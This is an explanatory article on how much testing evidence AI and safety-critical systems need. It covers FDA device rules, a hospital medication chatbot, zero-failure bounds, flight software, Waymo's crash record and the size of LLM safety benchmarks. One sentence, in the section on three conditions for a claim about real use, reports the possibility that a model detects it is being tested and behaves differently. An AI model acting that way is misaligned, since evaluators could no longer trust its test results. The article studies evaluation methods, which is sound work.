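# Verifying AI systems for high-stakes use: why it is hard and what counts as adequate evidence

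## What verification means, and why not every input can be tested

Verifying an AI system means checking that it meets its stated requirements. In medicine, aviation and driving, where one wrong output can injure somebody, regulators and buyers want this check done before a system goes into use. Engineers have verified conventional software for decades by inspecting it line by line, testing it and, in a few cases, proving it correct mathematically. These methods work poorly on generative models, which produce open-ended output such as text, usually by sampling, so the same input can give different outputs. The best-known kind, the large language model (LLM), now drafts clinical notes, answers patients' questions and advises doctors. The rules an LLM uses to answer a question about blood thinners come from training, not from a programmer, and they are spread over billions of numerical parameters,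 so an inspector cannot simply read them. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from running the system, and it is hard to know how many tests are enough.

A hospital might want to offer discharged patients an LLM chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting and ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so the chatbot should advise against the combination and refer the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. What would the hospital have to show before making the chatbot available?

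### Verification, validation and specification

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined verification and validation in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Verification provides objective evidence that the output of each stage of development meets the requirements for that stage. Validation checks that the software does what its users need, in the use its makers intend. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides on the device rule in force since February 2, 2026, summarizes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". Most of the 2002 guidance still stands; the FDA's later *Computer Software Assurance Production and Quality System Software* replaces only the section on software that manufacturers use in production and quality control.

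Tartal's example is a gadget that has to be portable. The firm defines "portable" as 3 lb, give or take 1 lb, and verifies the device by weighing it on a calibrated scale, which reads 3.2 lb. Validation comes when Coast Guard crews at several locations carry production units in their emergency bags and report that they hardly notice the weight. A device that weighed exactly 3 lb but did not fit in the bag would pass verification and fail validation.

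The medication chatbot can also pass verification but fail validation. Its makers might verify that every reply to a question naming warfarin and ibuprofen includes a bleeding warning. The chatbot could still fail validation because real patients write "my blood thinner" and "Advil", or because they read a long, careful reply and take the tablet anyway.

Both checks depend on a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. The FDA regards validation as impossible without one. A specification for a gadget's weight is easy to write. "Gives safe advice about medicines" is not a specification, because two pharmacists could disagree about whether a given reply meets it. The hospital can write narrower rules: never state a dose above the maximum on the label, warn whenever two drugs on a fixed interaction list appear together, and send anyone who describes an overdose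 to emergency care. Someone can check whether a reply follows each of these rules. But a chatbot could follow them all and still give poor advice, because written rules never fully capture the advice one wants.

A generative model can also do things outside its specification. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, describes a simple app in which a user enters a herb and a drug and gets a summary of their interactions from the literature. The FDA treats that app as low-risk. A version built on a generative model with too little control might invent an interaction, or recommend a different herb and drug as treatment, which is a medical function that nobody specified.

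The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, based a testing method on it. Testers choose test cases in the proportions in which users will produce them, so that the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in the field. For the chatbot, perhaps a third of questions would concern common painkillers, one in fifty would concern blood thinners, and one in ten thousand would come from somebody who has already swallowed too many tablets. The hospital does not know these proportions before launch, and a bad answer does the most harm in the rarest group.

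### How a language model writes an answer

An LLM processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, one of the company's tokenizers splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts 100,277 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary and 200,019 in GPT-4o's.

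Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe the writing process as a loop. The model takes in the text so far, known as the context, and computes for every token in the vocabulary a probability that it comes next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and passes the lengthened text back to the model. The loop ends when the draw produces a special end-of-text token or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

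P(reply | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose the model's reply to the warfarin question begins with "No" with probability 0.95, "Yes" with probability 0.002, and a harmless opening otherwise. Suppose too that every reply beginning with "Yes" goes on to approve the combination. Then about two in every thousand patients who type the identical question will get dangerous advice. A tester who asks the question once will almost certainly see a good answer, and even one who asks it a hundred times has about an 82% chance of seeing only good answers (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82).

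### The size of the input space

The input space is the set of all inputs a system could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a question can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so a question of 20 tokens can take

(10^5)^20 = 10^100

different forms. Twenty tokens is a short question, roughly sixteen words at the rate of 1.25 tokens per word that *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses. A vocabulary the size of GPT-4o's pushes the figure to about 10^106.

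Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no patient would type, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. If only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10^20 questions remain, and a machine that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years. The FDA accepts that generative devices cannot be tested on every input.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Musa and Ackerman described it in 1989, when input combinations already outnumbered any possible set of tests by many orders of magnitude, and a single bit out of thousands could separate an input that worked from one that failed. Testers coped by using the software's structure. For example, a calculator might work out a dose from body weight with one formula between 40 and 120 kg. A tester who has read the code can try values on either side of each limit and a few in the middle, and has good reason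 to trust the rest of the range because the same few lines of code handle all of it. Testers have no such guarantee with an LLM, which may treat similar inputs differently. Four features make an LLM's input space harder to sample than the calculator's.

The first difficulty is that an AI system's outputs can be random, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass the same test again. If the calculator gets 70 kg right, it will keep getting 70 kg right until somebody changes the code. FDA staff call a model "locked" if it returns the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An LLM that samples its replies fails the first condition even if its parameters never change. A setting called temperature controls how random the replies are by sharpening or flattening the probabilities before the model draws each token. Nazeri and colleagues sampled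 replies to one prompt from one model at two temperatures, and found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A hospital that tests at one temperature and deploys at another has not tested the system it is using. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always take the likeliest token, which removes most of the randomness but does not address the other three difficulties.

The wording of a request also varies. The FDA warned in 2024 that slightly rephrasing a request can produce a different response. In a conventional drug-interaction checker, the user picks "warfarin" from a menu. Chatbot users write "Coumadin", "warfrin" or "the pink pill for my clots", or mention the drug in the middle of a paragraph about a sore knee. A pharmacist would recognize these as the same question, but they are separate test inputs, and a pass on one is only partial evidence about the others.

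Long conversations add many more possible inputs, because each chatbot reply depends on everything said before it. Five patient messages of 20 tokens each can take 10^500 forms, even before counting the chatbot's own words. Testers also can't script these conversations very realistically in advance, because each patient message responds to the chatbot's previous reply, which is sampled at random. Tests made up of single questions miss cases where a patient mentions kidney disease at the start, chats about breakfast and side effects, and asks about ibuprofen eight messages later.

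The last difficulty is judging the results. The FDA wrote in 2002 that an expected result is an essential part of a software test case, because without it nobody can judge the actual result objectively. The calculator's output can be checked against the expected 250 mg. The warfarin question has thousands of acceptable replies, so there is no single expected result to compare a reply with. A reply can also be true in every sentence but leave out a crucial warning. A person or another model therefore has to judge each reply, and will miss some failures.

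### What a run of clean tests shows

Since nobody can test everything, the hospital has to test a sample and reason from it. Suppose it draws n questions at random from the operational profile, and suppose the chatbot fails on each with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n replies are good is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run a fluke. The usual convention is to allow that fluke a 5% chance and solve for p:

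(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that showed no failures. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would show no failures less than one time in twenty. Raising the confidence to 99% requires more tests, because the 3 becomes about 4.6. The following example applies the bound to a chatbot that answers a million questions a year.

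| Tests, all clean | Zero-failure bound | Failures a year it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. A chatbot that passes 300 tests may have a true failure rate of zero, but 300 tests are too few to distinguish it from one that fails ten thousand times a year. Lowering the limit to one failure a year would take three million tests without a failure, equal to three years of real use, and someone would have to mark each reply. Whether 100 failures a year is tolerable depends on what a failure does to the patient and how often the people who now answer these questions get them wrong.

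Medicine has long used this arithmetic. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* extends it to patient subgroups defined by age and sex.

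The chatbot's test gives a much weaker bound for subgroups. If one question in fifty concerns blood thinners, a test of 3,000 questions contains about 60 of them, and the zero-failure bound for that group is 3/60, or 5%. In a year with 20,000 such questions, that allows up to 1,000 failures, which equals the ceiling for the entire tool. A test with no failures therefore cannot rule out that every failure in use falls on the patients most likely to bleed. The hospital should probably include more blood-thinner questions in the test deliberately, but it would then have to reweight the results before estimating the tool's overall failure rate.

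The bound also depends on assumptions, and each can fail in a way that makes the chatbot look safer than it is. If the hospital writes 300 questions and asks each one a hundred times, it has 30,000 replies but only 300 independent samples of what patients ask. If the judge catches only half of the bad replies, finding no failures in n replies limits the rate of caught failures to 3/n, but the rate of all failures only to 6/n. Even one bad reply in 3,000 raises the upper limit from 1,000 failures a year to about 1,600. Fixing the fault does not restore the lower limit, because the repaired chatbot is a new system that has not been tested.

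Instead of sampling at random, Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful replies to a given prompt, then add up the exact probabilities of the ones they find. The total is a proven minimum for the chance of harm, even when that chance is far too small for ordinary sampling to detect. Because it is a minimum, whereas the zero-failure bound is a maximum, it can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and it covers only one prompt at a time.

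### Three conditions for a claim about real use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions that a test must meet before its result supports a claim about behaviour in deployment. The test needs enough cases, the cases have to resemble real use, and the result has to hold for cases outside the test. Kaur wrote these conditions for safety tests of language models, but regards them as the minimum for any inference from a sample to a population. The later cases from aviation, driving and medicine must meet the same conditions.

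The zero-failure bound gives the number of test cases needed to rule out a given failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 tests with no failures, which a hospital pharmacist could mark in a few days. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 such tests. Kaur audited published test suites and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

Test questions must match the operational profile, the mix of questions the chatbot will receive in real use, and more tests do not make up for a wrong profile. Thirty thousand questions that pharmacists wrote in full sentences, each with correct drug names and one clear request, tightly bound the chatbot's failure rate on pharmacists' questions but not on those of a frightened patient typing on a phone at night. A hospital can get closer to the real profile by drawing its questions from records of what patients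 already ask its telephone line, though people may well ask a machine different things. The profile will also change after launch, as new drugs arrive and patients learn what the chatbot is good for.

Even a test set that matches real use perfectly can fail the condition that results carry over, if the chatbot has in effect learned the test. Suppose the developers run 3,000 realistic questions, find 40 bad replies, adjust the system until all 40 come out right, and report no failures. The chatbot now does well partly because the developers adjusted it to answer those questions, and it could do no better on the next 3,000 than it would have at the start. The same problem arises if the test questions were in the model's training data. Kaur adds the possibility that a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, in which case more questions of the same kind would mostly measure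 its test behaviour again.

Test results may not carry over to a new version of a system, just as they may not carry over to new questions. The FDA reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product was on the market. The agency therefore requires the maker to re-establish the software's validation after any change, however small. A hospital that uses an outside company's LLM may not control when the model changes, and may not hear about it when it does.

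## Flight software and driverless cars: counting failure-free operation

Aviation engineers learned early that a long record without failures is weak evidence that a system works when failures have to be extremely rare. In many modern airliners, the pilot moves a stick and software determines how far the control surfaces move, so a software failure could bring the aircraft down. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long someone would have to test such software before trusting it.

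Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10^-9, or one in a billion, on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is

10 hours / 10^-9 = 10^10 hours,

which is about 1.1 million years. A tester who runs one copy and waits for a single failure should expect to wait that long. Running more copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, to 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely stretch beyond ten, because each copy is an expensive set of redundant computers. Even these figures are lenient, since one failure is very thin evidence about a rate. To support the target at 95% confidence with a clean run, the zero-failure bound requires three times as long, about 3.4 million years for one copy.

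### Why repairs and backup versions do not rescue the claim

When a program fails in testing, developers fix the fault and continue testing, and the gaps between failures get longer. Reliability growth models extrapolate from those gaps to predict how reliable the latest version is, without testing it from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted curve each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so to meet the target it must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10^15. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other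 five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All of these figures depend on the curve keeping its shape at failure rates too low for anyone to check.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using failure records from a real project. By the end of the record, total testing time was about 70 times the mean time to failure achieved, and the multiple was still rising. At that ratio, a program that fails once in a thousand hours has already had some 70,000 hours of testing and repair. They also cited IBM data on large systems, in which about a third of the known faults each surfaced only about once in 5,000 years of running. Users found these faults only because so many copies were in use. Fixing one of them barely changes the failure rate, yet a program that contains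 a thousand of them will fail about every five years.

Another approach is to have backups. Aircraft carry several computers that vote, so the working ones can outvote a faulty one. Identical copies of a program contain the same faults, however, so for software the usual proposal is to have separate teams write versions from one specification. Suppose there are three versions and each fails on one run in a million. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three runs in 10^12, and a system that runs once a second will fail with a probability of about 10^-8 per hour. Testers could then establish the system's tiny failure rate from modest tests of each version.

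The calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli's figure for the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people tend to go wrong on the same difficult cases. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Voting among versions may still make a system safer, but multiplying their failure rates together won't show by how much.

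A long test also cannot settle whether a particular set of versions is independent enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. They actually fail together once in 10^7 hours, a thousand times as often. A tester who ran the system for a century would most likely see no joint failure.

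### Slow systems, and whether a chatbot is one

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that rarely produces an output has fewer chances to fail during a flight or a working day. If a tester can also run each case much faster than cases arrive in practice, a short test covers years of operation. The table gives their expected test times for the same target, a failure probability of 10^-9 in ten hours, when each test takes a tenth of a second.

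| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

This did not help with flight control, which cannot slow down. They also warned that slower systems usually need more computing time for each output, which cancels much of the gain.

A chatbot looks easier to test this way. The hospital's medication chatbot receives a million questions a year, or about one every 30 seconds, but a data center can generate many replies at once. Suppose the hospital would accept one dangerous reply in ten years, or one in ten million. It would need 30 million test replies without a dangerous one, which would take about 35 days at ten replies a second.

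Someone still has to judge whether each reply is good. Butler and Finelli made this point about ordinary software, where checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each of the 30 million replies would need 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 working years. A second LLM could grade the replies in days, and if it missed a few bad ones at random, the bound would loosen only slightly.

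But the misses may well not be random. A judge trained on much the same text as the chatbot may make the same mistake about a drug, and it would then pass every reply containing that mistake, however many there were. This is the problem of joint failures again, with the chatbot and its judge as the two versions. Fast testing therefore helps most with failures that a simple check can recognize reliably, such as a dose above the maximum on the label, and much less with advice that two pharmacists might disagree about.

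### What aviation relies on instead

Regulators approve software-controlled aircraft mainly by looking at how the manufacturer developed the software, and do not require tests that prove a failure rate of one in a billion. The industry standard, DO-178C, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. For the top grade, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. Much of the work must be checked by someone who didn't do it. Tests must also show that each condition in each decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software that meets these rules.

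Manufacturers add redundancy. The Airbus A320, for example, has more than one type of flight-control computer, each with different hardware and software, and a limited mechanical backup. Designers also try to keep the most critical functions simple enough for a reviewer to understand completely.

These practices have a good record, but nobody knows how much each one lowers the failure rate. Butler and Finelli accepted that no experiment could compare backup versions with mathematical proof at such low failure rates, so engineers would have to choose between them on other grounds.

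Much of the process does not transfer to an LLM. A developer cannot trace the requirement "warn about bleeding" to particular parameters among billions, and testing every line of the program around the model gives almost no evidence about the model's advice. Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks for aircraft, but not of anything like an LLM. Simplicity and redundancy transfer more easily. A hospital could put a short conventional program between the chatbot and the patient to block any reply with a dose above the label's maximum, and a reviewer could read the whole program.

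### How many miles without a death

Butler and Finelli saw two alternatives for life-critical software, and liked neither. One was to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, and the other was to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Relaxing the requirement is more reasonable for cars, because the system to beat is a human driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 mph, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, which is about 2,700 times as often as the flight software in the 1993 example is allowed to fail.

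They then asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher:

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting it would show only that the cars' fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show the cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them into service.

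Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. That is about 1% short of RAND's figure.

The near-match does not mean that Waymo has almost passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately. It combines them with serious injuries, and says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death than its human benchmark predicts, a difference of 55 crashes. These two figures imply three such crashes where 58 would be expected, so at most three crashes in the record can have killed somebody.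 (Waymo's count omits crashes in which nothing touched its car, and any for which it could not get the police report.)

With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly RAND's rate for human drivers. With three, the limit is about 2.9, more than twice the human rate.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every driver in a crash. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. At that same rate, the chance of three or fewer is about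 15%, and the chance of none is about 1 in 400.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, driven through the end of 2024. Human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers. This avoids arguments about blame, but when there are only a few deaths, most of them could be due to other people's driving. In August 2026, for example, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). That crash happened too late to be included in Waymo's June figures.

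### Injury crashes and the human benchmark

Injuries are common enough to allow a much clearer comparison. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, they had about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the remaining doubt is whether the human benchmark is fair.

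Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes matching the human data to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. The comparison excludes freeways. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total.

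Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the human crash rate. By a national estimate, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human count to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often dense areas with more crashes. Both adjustments are sensible, and without the first the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's figures for individual cities show how much the result depends on the benchmark.

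| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction therefore comes from the estimate of how badly people drive, or at least of how dangerous their streets are.

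Waymo produced this analysis itself, so the IIHS study is a valuable check. Teoh and his co-authors read the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the federal government and excluded crashes too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police, whereas Waymo had added unreported crashes to the human total. This left 64 crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81% below it for those with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, despite the different adjustments.

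The check is not entirely independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report their miles, and Teoh and colleagues could not compute rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish little or no mileage data. They acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Results also varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

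Some of the advantage has little to do with driving skill. Almost half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars don't explain the whole advantage, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating that average shows that replacing an average mile of human driving with a Waymo mile would reduce injuries, which is the right comparison for public policy, but it doesn't show that the car drives better than a sober, attentive person.

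The cars also drive on only some roads. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that they use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although neither figure is a crash rate. Waymo's five cities get hardly any snow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems about right.

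### New software and new roads

Waymo's 271 million miles span multiple versions of its software. Interviewed for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the company keeps changing its cars and software, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo answers that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes per version for reliable statistics, and that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety features.

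How serious this is depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo's fleet drives ten million miles in a matter of weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about seven at their average rate. A few weeks of service can therefore confirm that a new release still injures far fewer people than human drivers do, but a modest worsening would be easy to miss. No single release is likely to drive far enough to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

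A system with a good record can run into problems on a different kind of road, as Waymo's did on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026 the company reviewed six events from that month involving freeway construction, and in May it restricted freeway driving. In June it recalled all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the cars could enter construction zones at speed, either because they did not recognize the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It was Waymo's sixth recall, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Earlier recalls involved flooded roads and illegal driving around school buses.

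The remedy was a software update, which Waymo began installing on June 16, according to its recall report, published by the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July, according to Sataua. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

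The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Butler and Finelli distrusted the assumption that an attempted fix removes the fault, and in this case the assumption proved wrong within months.

Waymo's injury statistics could not have revealed any of this in advance. They exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. Including freeways would still have missed the November incidents, because Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator acted on how the cars behaved, without waiting for an injury.

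### Evidence that came from deployment

Waymo did have evidence before it removed the human driver. It prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it assesses each new release against set criteria. In one simulation study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Results like these can justify a cautious launch, but they depend on how well the simulation represents other road users, and they do not give a crash rate.

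The crash rate came from cars carrying passengers through ordinary traffic. Waymo defends early deployment with another RAND study, which modeled both releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. It found that releasing them earlier prevented more harm. That argument assumes the cars are already at least slightly safer than human drivers when they are released, which nobody can measure beforehand.

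Other companies ran the same kind of trial with worse results. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programs shut down. Waymo's record turned out well, but it includes about 180 injury crashes, and the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in them had not agreed to take part in a test.

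## Language model safety tests: what a clean result shows

Testing a language model is much cheaper than testing a car, and a failure in the test injures nobody. Before releasing a model, developers usually run it on safety benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule) and count the harmful replies. Kaur audited eight such benchmarks to determine what a count of zero would prove.

A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 gets through 520 prompts without a failure with probability

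0.999^520 ≈ 0.594.

AdvBench, one of the most widely cited benchmarks, has 520 prompts, so a model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result on it 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks has 2,100. More common harms are much easier to rule out. For a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight benchmarks have at least that many.

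Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, so the audit assesses the length of the tests and does not show how dangerous any model is. The audit also puts different kinds of tests on one scale. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

The 59% is the chance that an unsafe model passes. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how likely a model that has passed is to be unsafe. To work that out, it needs the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a safe model and an unsafe model would produce the observed result. If a safe model would produce it ten times as often, the odds that the model is safe go up tenfold. If both would produce it equally often, the result is no evidence of whether the model is safe.

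Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio in favor of the safer model is

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n,

where p is the unsafe model's failure rate. (Kaur writes the ratio the other way up.) The table gives the result for 520 prompts. The last column is for a hospital that began by thinking the two models equally likely.

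| Unsafe model fails on | Unsafe model passes cleanly | Safer model passes cleanly | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a model with a clean sheet is the unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 1.03 | 49% |

If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, it should fail about five times in 520, so a clean result would be surprising. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is only 0.05. The unsafe model and one that fails half as often would then both pass almost every time, so the hospital learns very little from the test. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails is less demanding, but it does not help much. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the unsafe model, the model that never fails is only 1.7 times as likely to produce a clean result.

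A single failure can be evidence for or against a model's safety, depending on how often an unsafe model would fail. If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, one failure in 520 raises the odds that the model is the unsafe one by a factor of 1.5. If it fails on 1 in 100, one failure favors the safer model by a factor of nearly seven, because the unsafe model should have failed about five times. Kaur describes a clean run as outweighing a single failure at that rate. The clean run is stronger evidence, but both results favor the safer model. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce such a reply, which no clean run can rule out.

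The ratio the hospital needs depends on how bad its mistakes would be. Suppose it starts from even odds that the chatbot is safe and thinks that launching an unsafe one would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe chatbot would fail on 1 in 100, about 9,200 at 1 in 1,000, and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000. Showing that a new version is better than the old one is harder than certifying a single version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version.

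### Why 520 prompts can count as 150

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent draw. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, however, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle its siblings well too. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the average size of a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The zero-failure bound rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

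Developers rarely publish enough for a reader to make this correction. Kaur cites a report by the AI company Anthropic on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a reply that counted as harmful. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful replies. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of replies that were harmful, which is the rate that matters for deployment because users receive individual replies. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

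The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, to 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real questions. This gap is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate people trying to misuse a model, which most real users are not doing. It still matters a good deal to the hospital, because a chatbot's refusal of 520 harmful requests is almost no evidence of how it answers a patient with a sore knee who takes warfarin.

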